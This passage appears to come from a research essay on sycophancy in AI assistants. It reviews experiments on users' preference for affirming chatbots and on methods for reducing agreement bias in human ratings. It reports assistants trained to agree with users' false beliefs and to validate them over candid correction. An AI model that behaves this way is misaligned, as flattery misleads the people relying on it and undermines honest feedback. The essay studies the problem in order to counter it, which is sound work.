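People also say they want less comfort from AI than from each other. Ibrahim and colleagues had 228 people describe a personal situation and rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from an AI system or from someone close to them. Those asked about someone close rated understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) as much more important than those asked about an AI did. Ratings of practical advice and new perspectives were about the same in both groups.

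Affirming assistants mostly provide the kind of support people say they want from friends. Another 391 people discussed a situation with either the affirming assistant or the neutral one. They rated the affirming one higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54) and for validation (d = 0.73), but the ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (d = 0.07). When people could choose between assistants, most chose the affirming one.

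Someone can sincerely want the truth and still choose the agreeable assistant because she thinks it is telling her the truth. In the experiments on personal conflicts, agreement raised scores by 6% to 9% on a moral trust questionnaire that included questions about whether the AI was truthful and genuine, among other things. Some people, though, probably do want agreement even when they say they want the truth.

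The questions also bring different situations to mind. Someone who hears "What do you want from AI?" may think of medical facts or train times, where a pleasant falsehood is useless. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say whether they would rather use the chatbot then or save it for a later decision. They asked for it more often when there was a correct answer and less often when the decision was a moral one. Their choices therefore showed that they wanted accuracy too, at least where they expected the chatbot to provide it.

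People may also see the value of criticism without enjoying it. In Hall and Hart's experiment, people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies, but they were less keen to use it again. Each person used only one chatbot, so nobody had to choose between learning and enjoyment. Ibrahim and colleagues' study comes closer to showing such a choice, because people who picked the affirming assistant had tried the others, and when they gave their reasons, they mostly praised it for understanding them.

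A company that asks users only whether they enjoyed a conversation or would come back will miss what they learned. Asking about learning as well might give candid answers more credit, but people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. Feedback from the accuracy-first version led people to add more words to their emails than feedback from the mildly sycophantic one, but the finished emails did not differ significantly in quality, as scored by an automated grader.

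### How much approval candour might cost

If companies have already tuned their assistants to please users, that would explain why approval levels off near the default. A company that adjusts an assistant to raise its ratings will stop when further changes no longer help. This leaves the default close to the peak, so making the assistant more or less agreeable will lower its ratings.

Users preferred the April update to a less agreeable version, which seems to contradict this. But the two versions also differed in other ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 shows that people can prefer a new model for reasons other than agreement. The ratings may also differ because users give a thumbs-up after a single answer, while the participants in these experiments judged a whole conversation.

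Near a peak in satisfaction, small changes usually lower satisfaction very little. The accuracy-first version scored 0.64 points below the default for satisfaction. If satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from the default, a version halfway between the two would score only 0.16 points below the default. If satisfaction instead rises in a straight line up to the default and then levels off, the halfway version would score 0.32 points lower. In the first case, a company could make its assistant noticeably more candid with only a quarter of the accuracy-first version's loss in satisfaction.

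None of these experiments tested an assistant that was only slightly more candid than the default. Their candid assistants condemned or challenged the user, avoided all validation, or had firm instructions to put accuracy before agreement. An assistant that behaved like the default but raised a single good objection when it had one might lose hardly any approval, as Garrett's work on news stories also suggests.

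Researchers could measure how approval changes across the full range of agreeableness by giving each person one of five versions of the same assistant, two less agreeable than the default and two more agreeable, all with the same tone. Half the participants would discuss a practical decision and half a personal conflict. Distinguishing a loss of 0.16 points from one of 0.32 would require a margin of error of about 0.08 points, roughly a third of the margin in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study would need about ten times as many people, or around 500 for each version. If approval levels off only for practical decisions, people discussing a personal conflict should still rate the two most agreeable versions higher than the default.

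## Whether accountability, payment for accuracy and self-affirmation reduce the bias

A company could try to change how people rate answers, instead of correcting for their preference for agreement afterwards. Psychologists and economists have tried to make people's judgments less self-serving by asking them to justify their judgments to someone (accountability), paying them to be right, and having them think about something they value before they read something unwelcome (self-affirmation). Most of this research is about essays, politics and health, so applying it to ratings of AI answers involves some guesswork.

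### Grading one's own essay

Accountability can make people judge their own work more harshly. In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002) asked 77 students to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars, then grade their own essays for qualities such as clarity, style and logic. Before grading, 41 learned they would have to defend their grades in a ten-minute conversation with someone described as a prize-winning graduate student in logic and English composition. The other 36 believed their grades were anonymous and would go to researchers at another university.

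Three more experiments used similar methods. The table shows the average grade students gave themselves. The d values are calculated from the published averages and test results.

| Experiment | Had to justify grades | Did not | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (grades from 1 to 9) | 6.31 | 6.82 | 0.45 |
| 2 (grades from 1 to 11) | 7.71 | 9.43 | 2.1 |
| 3 (grades from 1 to 11) | 7.21 | 8.27 | 0.64 |
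| 4 (grades from 1 to 11) | 7.09 | 7.79 | 0.40 |

The effect in the second experiment is suspiciously large for such a small change in procedure. The other three experiments suggest a drop of about half a standard deviation.

The later experiments also tested why the grades fell. In the second, all the students knew that Chris Becker would see their essay and grades, but half thought Chris was an expert and half thought Chris was still at high school. Students graded themselves more harshly for the expert. Having to justify the grades lowered them for both readers, so students weren't just trying to look modest in front of an expert.

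In the third experiment, some students had to justify their grades in writing but remained anonymous. Their average grade was 7.94, not significantly different from the 8.27 of students who didn't have to justify theirs. With 50 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, being identifiable seems to matter more than having to write a justification.

In the fourth experiment, Chris had a reputation for being either very judgmental or very relaxed. Students who had to justify their grades gave themselves an average of 6.37 if they expected a judgmental reader and 7.78 if they expected a relaxed one. Those who expected a judgmental reader also said they were thinking more about their weaknesses as writers. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that people who expect someone to evaluate them focus on their weaknesses and therefore grade themselves lower. They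 measured this focus only after the grading, so the low grades could have caused it. But a follow-up experiment in *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?* also supports their explanation.

Nobody else graded the essays, so it isn't clear that the harsher grades were more accurate. If a student's essay deserved an 8, giving it a 7 to avoid seeming conceited made the grade less accurate. The students may also have kept their private opinions and changed only what they wrote down.

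### What people do when they expect to justify themselves

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told The Atlantic that most forms of it don't improve judgment. Whether accountability helps depends largely on what people know about their audience and whether they have already taken a position.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some gave their opinions anonymously. Others expected to justify them to another participant, who was either a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts about each issue before stating an opinion, and half did so afterwards.

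The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. People who considered only one side of an issue scored 1, those who recognised two sides scored 3, and those who worked out how the two sides were related scored 5 or more. The last two columns show how liberal people's opinions were, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, opinion first |
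|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

When people wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, those who didn't know their audience's views thought in more complex ways. They couldn't simply say what the audience wanted to hear, so they seem to have considered possible objections. Those who knew the audience's views moved their opinions towards those views. People who had already stated an opinion mostly used their thoughts to defend it, especially if they expected to have to justify themselves.

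Even the most self-critical group averaged only about 2, so most of its members still fell some way short of giving both sides proper weight. The score also measures complexity rather than accuracy, and a person can recognise two sides of a question that has only one good answer.

Tetlock and colleagues also ran experiments that did measure errors. They report that accountability made people less attached to their first impressions and less overconfident when predicting how others would behave, but that making the task seem more important increased overconfidence.

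Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and expect the audience to care about how they reached their judgment, not just what they decided. The 1989 results suggest that advance notice isn't enough. Everyone with an audience knew about it before stating an opinion, but those who stated an opinion before writing their thoughts still became defensive.

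These conditions may be rare at work, where people usually know what their boss or client wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff judged information about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable over what was most accurate.

### Paying for correct answers

Payment for accuracy gives people a reason to be right even if nobody asks them to explain their answers. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested such payments in two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, using questions about the American economy, such as the unemployment rate. Republicans had a reason to make the economy sound better than it was, and Democrats to make it sound worse.

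Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors that favored their own party and 28.1% were errors that favored the other, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. When the researchers paid $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the bias fell to 6.1 points.

In the second survey, the researchers also tried simply telling people that accurate answers were very important. The table shows the results for partisans whose questions didn't mention Bush.

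| Answers | No incentive | Appeal for accuracy | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that suited own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Error that suited other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |

The appeal cost nothing and seems to have reduced bias about as much as payment did. But it hardly increased the number of correct answers, because people made fewer errors in their own party's favour and more in the other's. An appeal like this would still be useful to a company that mainly wanted to stop ratings from leaning towards agreement, but it wouldn't teach an assistant to be right more often. The survey's evidence for both effects is also fairly weak, because neither would be significant on a two-sided test.

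Mentioning Bush in the questions seemed to increase bias and roughly halve the effect of the incentives, although the drop in the incentives' effect could be due to chance. An appeal for accuracy may therefore help less when a question reminds raters which side they are on.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Eight were true and eight were false, and each group was split evenly between headlines that suited Democrats and headlines that suited Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers.

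Payment for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30%. In the first experiment, it raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. They believed 52% of these with payment and 38% without it. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. If the same pattern held for AI ratings, paying raters would make them more willing to accept true answers they disliked, but no better at rejecting false answers that flattered them.

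In the second experiment, offering people money to identify headlines that members of their own party would like made them less accurate at telling true headlines from false ones. The researchers scored accuracy as the number of true headlines a person accepted minus the number of false ones. The average was 3.01 for people offered money only for accuracy, 1.78 for those offered it only for predicting approval, 2.42 for those offered it for both, and 2.02 for those offered none.

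This matters when a rating procedure asks people to imagine being the user, as the one for HH-RLHF did. A rater who tries to work out what the user would like may pay less attention to whether the answer is true, even if she is also told to be accurate.

### Belief or only what people say

Payment might change what people believe, or only what they tell a researcher. A Democrat might know that unemployment is low but say it is high to express her opinion of a Republican president. Prior and colleagues think such answers explain part of the bias they found. Without incentives, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers, but this pattern disappeared with incentives, so they evidently had the knowledge to answer more accurately.

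Some participants may also have guessed what the fact-checkers wanted them to say. To check this, Rathje and colleagues offered some people no money but promised them feedback on their accuracy and told them that most people value accuracy and that sharing false news hurts a person's reputation. These people accepted 44% of true headlines from the other side, compared with 35% for people with no incentive and 49% for people offered payment. The increase without payment suggests that participants weren't just guessing to earn the dollar, although the promise of feedback could also have encouraged them to guess the official answer.

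The distinction between real and expressed beliefs isn't always clear. Bullock and Lenz (2019) point out in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that people make up many survey answers on the spot instead of reporting an existing belief. Someone who has never thought about the unemployment rate has no existing belief to hide, so payment may only make her think longer before she answers.

People seem to believe much of what they say about unfamiliar claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) tested this with summaries of 20 little-known findings from academic journals, half of them altered to say the opposite. Each claim suited either liberals or conservatives. In the first of three experiments, participants who weren't paid for accuracy accepted 68% of true claims that suited their side and 40% of those that didn't.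 With 10 cents to gain or lose on each judgment, the figures were 66% and 47%.

In the second experiment, the stakes were 15 times as high, but payment reduced bias by 22%, compared with 34% in the first. This suggests that 10 cents was enough to make people try. The two experiments recruited people from different websites, so the smaller reduction doesn't show that higher stakes work less well.

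The third experiment gave participants a way to avoid risk. They gained and lost nothing by calling a claim false. In one version, correctly calling a claim true earned them 50 cents, but wrongly calling one true cost them $1.50. Anyone who wanted to maximise their earnings should therefore have called a claim true only if they were more than 75% sure:

0.75 × $0.50 - 0.25 × $1.50 = $0

Bias still fell by only about 40%. If people had been using their politics to choose between claims they were very unsure about, this version should have removed most of the bias. They seem to have been confident about many of their mistakes.

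These papers report similar reductions in bias, but their interpretations differ. Rathje and colleagues emphasise that payment removed 30% of the bias, and Stein and colleagues emphasise that two thirds or more remained. A company that paid raters for accuracy could get better preference data even if payment only stopped them from giving answers they don't believe in order to support their side, but the errors they sincerely believe would remain.

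Even a partial reduction in the bias could matter when an assistant is trained hard to get high scores. In an earlier example, raters chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, and training raised an assistant's agreement with a false belief from 20% to 74%. If paying raters for accuracy removed 30% of the difference in reward between the agreeing and correcting answers, they would choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time. Agreement would then rise to 57% instead of 74%, which is still nearly three times the rate before training.

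### Problems that more effort doesn't solve

Payment can also fail because people don't know how to find the right answer. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than most of them made in a month.

The larger bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems, but their performance improved clearly on only one of six tasks, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Even with $130 at stake, they got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Sixty-eight researchers and students had predicted, on average, that the larger bonus would improve performance by 25%.

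One problem asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. About 1% of women in the problem have cancer. The test gives a positive result for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. By Bayes' rule, the answer is:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Most students gave a much higher number because they paid too little attention to how rare cancer was. If a patient got a risk estimate of 80% from one chatbot and 8% from another, a rater who made the same mistake would prefer the wrong answer, 80%, and a bonus for accuracy probably wouldn't change the rater's mind.

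Another was the selection task, also invented by Wason. A friend says that every card in his deck with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student has to choose which to turn over to test this. The right cards are 8 and brown, because only an even number with brown on the other side would prove the friend wrong. People often turn over the green card instead, although nothing on its back could break the rule.

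Only 14% of answers to this problem were right. But in a problem with the same logical structure, where students had to find out whether anyone in a bar was breaking the law against drinking under 18, 57% correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Similarly, 11% of answers to problems like the mammogram one were roughly right when the problem used percentages, and 26% were when it used numbers of women and a diagram.

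Changing how a problem looked therefore helped far more than multiplying the bonus by 100. For AI ratings, this suggests that companies might do better to give raters the information they need than to pay them more. They could show a worked calculation, for example, or the strongest objection to each answer. Raters would also need to trust this help, and they may not if it contradicts their opinion.

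### Writing about something one values

Accountability and payment give people a reason to be accurate, while self-affirmation is meant to make them less defensive. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed that people can cope with a threat to one part of their self-image by thinking about another part that matters to them. In a typical exercise, people choose a value such as family or creativity and write for a few minutes about why it matters to them. A comparison group writes about something they care less about.

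In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele gave people evidence against their views on the death penalty. Those who had done a self-affirmation exercise found the evidence more persuasive than those who hadn't. In another experiment, about abortion, people who had affirmed themselves were more critical of an advocate for their own side. A company would want a similar response from a rater who reads an agreeable but weak answer.

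Later research found smaller effects. In 2015, Epton and colleagues pooled experiments on health messages, such as warnings about smoking. Self-affirmation made people more willing to accept the message (d = 0.17) and to say they would change their behaviour (d = 0.14), and it had a somewhat larger effect on their actual behaviour (d = 0.32). A d of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen person who did the self-affirmation exercise would have about a 55% chance of being more accepting than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

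In politics, self-affirmation has had mostly disappointing results. Nyhan and Reifler (2019) found that it didn't reliably reduce false beliefs, whereas showing people the facts in a graph did. Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams and found that self-affirmation exercises had little effect on political attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories or opinions of news sources.

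One possible reason is that a warning about smoking threatens a smoker's view of herself, while being wrong about the budget deficit may matter little to a person's self-worth. If so, self-affirmation should help more when an assistant criticises a user's essay than when it corrects a political fact she has wrong. The leaflet experiments fit this idea, since students who had written about one of their good traits responded less warmly to flattery.

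Self-affirmation still looks like a poor way to reduce bias in ratings. Few users would write about their family before rating an answer. A company could ask paid raters to do it, but they might judge hundreds of answers a week, and the exercise may stop working when they repeat it.

### Asking raters for reasons

Many rating forms could ask for written reasons, but the order matters. A rater who picks an answer and then explains her choice will probably defend it, like the people who stated an opinion before writing their thoughts. A better form would ask her what is right and wrong with each answer before asking which she prefers. In the 2007 research on introspection by Sedikides and colleagues, explaining why they might or might not have a trait seemed to make people flatter themselves less, which is another reason to ask for both sides.

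Anonymity could undo the benefit. Students who justified their grades anonymously graded themselves about as generously as students who justified nothing, and a crowdworker who types a reason under an identification number is in much the same position. A company could instead tell raters that a reviewer will know their names and discuss some of their judgments with them. It would have to tell them this before they start.

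The reviewer's opinions should also be hard to guess, or raters may copy them. Copying isn't always bad, since a rater who follows guidelines against rewarding flattery only to please the reviewer will still penalise flattery. But if raters suspect the company wants warm, encouraging answers, accountability could make the ratings more sycophantic.

Asking raters to give reasons won't help if they don't know that an answer is wrong or has left something out. Writing reasons also takes time, so it doesn't suit ordinary users, who rarely leave any feedback, even an emoji.

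An experiment could separate these effects by giving raters pairs of answers, one that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Half the raters would write their reasons before choosing and half afterwards. Within each group, half would expect to discuss their reasons by name and half would remain anonymous. If the older research applies, raters who write first and expect a discussion should choose the correction most often. Raters who choose first might pick the correction less often if they expect a discussion than if they don't.

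### Checking raters against known answers

A company could mix in questions with known answers and pay raters for getting them right. Raters wouldn't know which questions affected their pay, so they would have a reason to answer all of them carefully. This should reduce careless ratings and some of their preference for answers that support their own side.

It would do less about sincere mistakes, as the research on unfamiliar claims suggests. But a company can also use the checks to identify raters who make these mistakes and give their ratings less weight, which payment alone can't do. Even after 100 checks, though, the margin of error on a rater's accuracy is about 10 percentage points, too large to reliably tell a rater who is right 65% of the time from one who is right 70%.

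The checks should include answers that are pleasant but wrong. A rater can do well on questions about capital cities and still give a high rating to an answer that calls a user's weak business plan brilliant. If the checks are easy to recognise, raters may be careful with those and rush through the rest.

Raters could also be allowed to say they don't know. In an experiment that Prior and colleagues describe, Bullock and others paid people for admitting ignorance as well as for correct answers, which reduced partisan bias more than paying for correct answers alone. A safe option had much less effect in the research by Stein and colleagues, where people were often confidently wrong. Letting raters say they don't know should therefore help most on questions where they know they are guessing.

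### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers become easier to judge later. A user who follows advice about a broken boiler will soon know whether the advice worked. A company could ask raters to predict which of two pieces of advice will turn out better, then pay them for accuracy once the result is known.

The payment can reward honesty. Suppose a rater says there is a probability p that answer A will turn out better. She receives 1 - (1 - p)² dollars if it does and 1 - p² dollars if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is q, she expects to earn:

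1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)²

She can't change the first two terms, so she earns most by making the last one zero, which means reporting p = q. If she thinks the probability is 70% but says 90% because she likes the answer, she expects to earn 4 cents less than if she had said 70%.

Under this rule, if she often says she is 90% sure of answers that turn out better only half the time, she will earn an average of 59 cents on them, while someone who says 50% every time will earn 75 cents. The rule doesn't make her belief correct, but after enough questions the company will know not to trust her confidence.

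Judging advice by its outcome is also difficult, because good advice can turn out badly through bad luck and some results take years. People also see only the result of the advice they took. If an assistant persuades a woman to withdraw a job application, she won't find out whether she would have got the job, so she can't tell whether the advice was good.

Asking users to rate an answer again after acting on it is simpler but may not remove the bias. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers with insecure jobs who had to answer to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy. A man who quit his job because a chatbot encouraged him may likewise insist that the advice was good. Asking him what happened, such as whether he has found another job, would probably be better than asking whether he still likes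 the answer.

A delay without new information is even less promising, since it helped the flattering store in the leaflet experiments. The benefit of waiting has to come from what people learn in the meantime.

### Outside raters and questions without a known answer

Outside raters are easier to hold accountable than users, because a company can train them, check their answers and discuss their reasons with them. But they know less about the user's situation, so it may be best for outside raters to check factual claims and for users to report what happened.

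Many personal questions have no correct answer to check against. If a user asks whether to forgive her sister, no expert has the answer, and even a happy reconciliation wouldn't prove that forgiving her was right. Paying raters to match the majority would mostly reward them for guessing what others think.

Accountability can still help with such questions, because a reviewer doesn't need to know the right answer to ask how a rater reached her judgment. The reviewer might ask whether she considered the sister's side, or noticed that the user had left out how the quarrel began. This could make her less likely to reward an answer just for taking the user's side. Accountability can't settle disagreements about values, and two careful raters may still prefer opposite answers.
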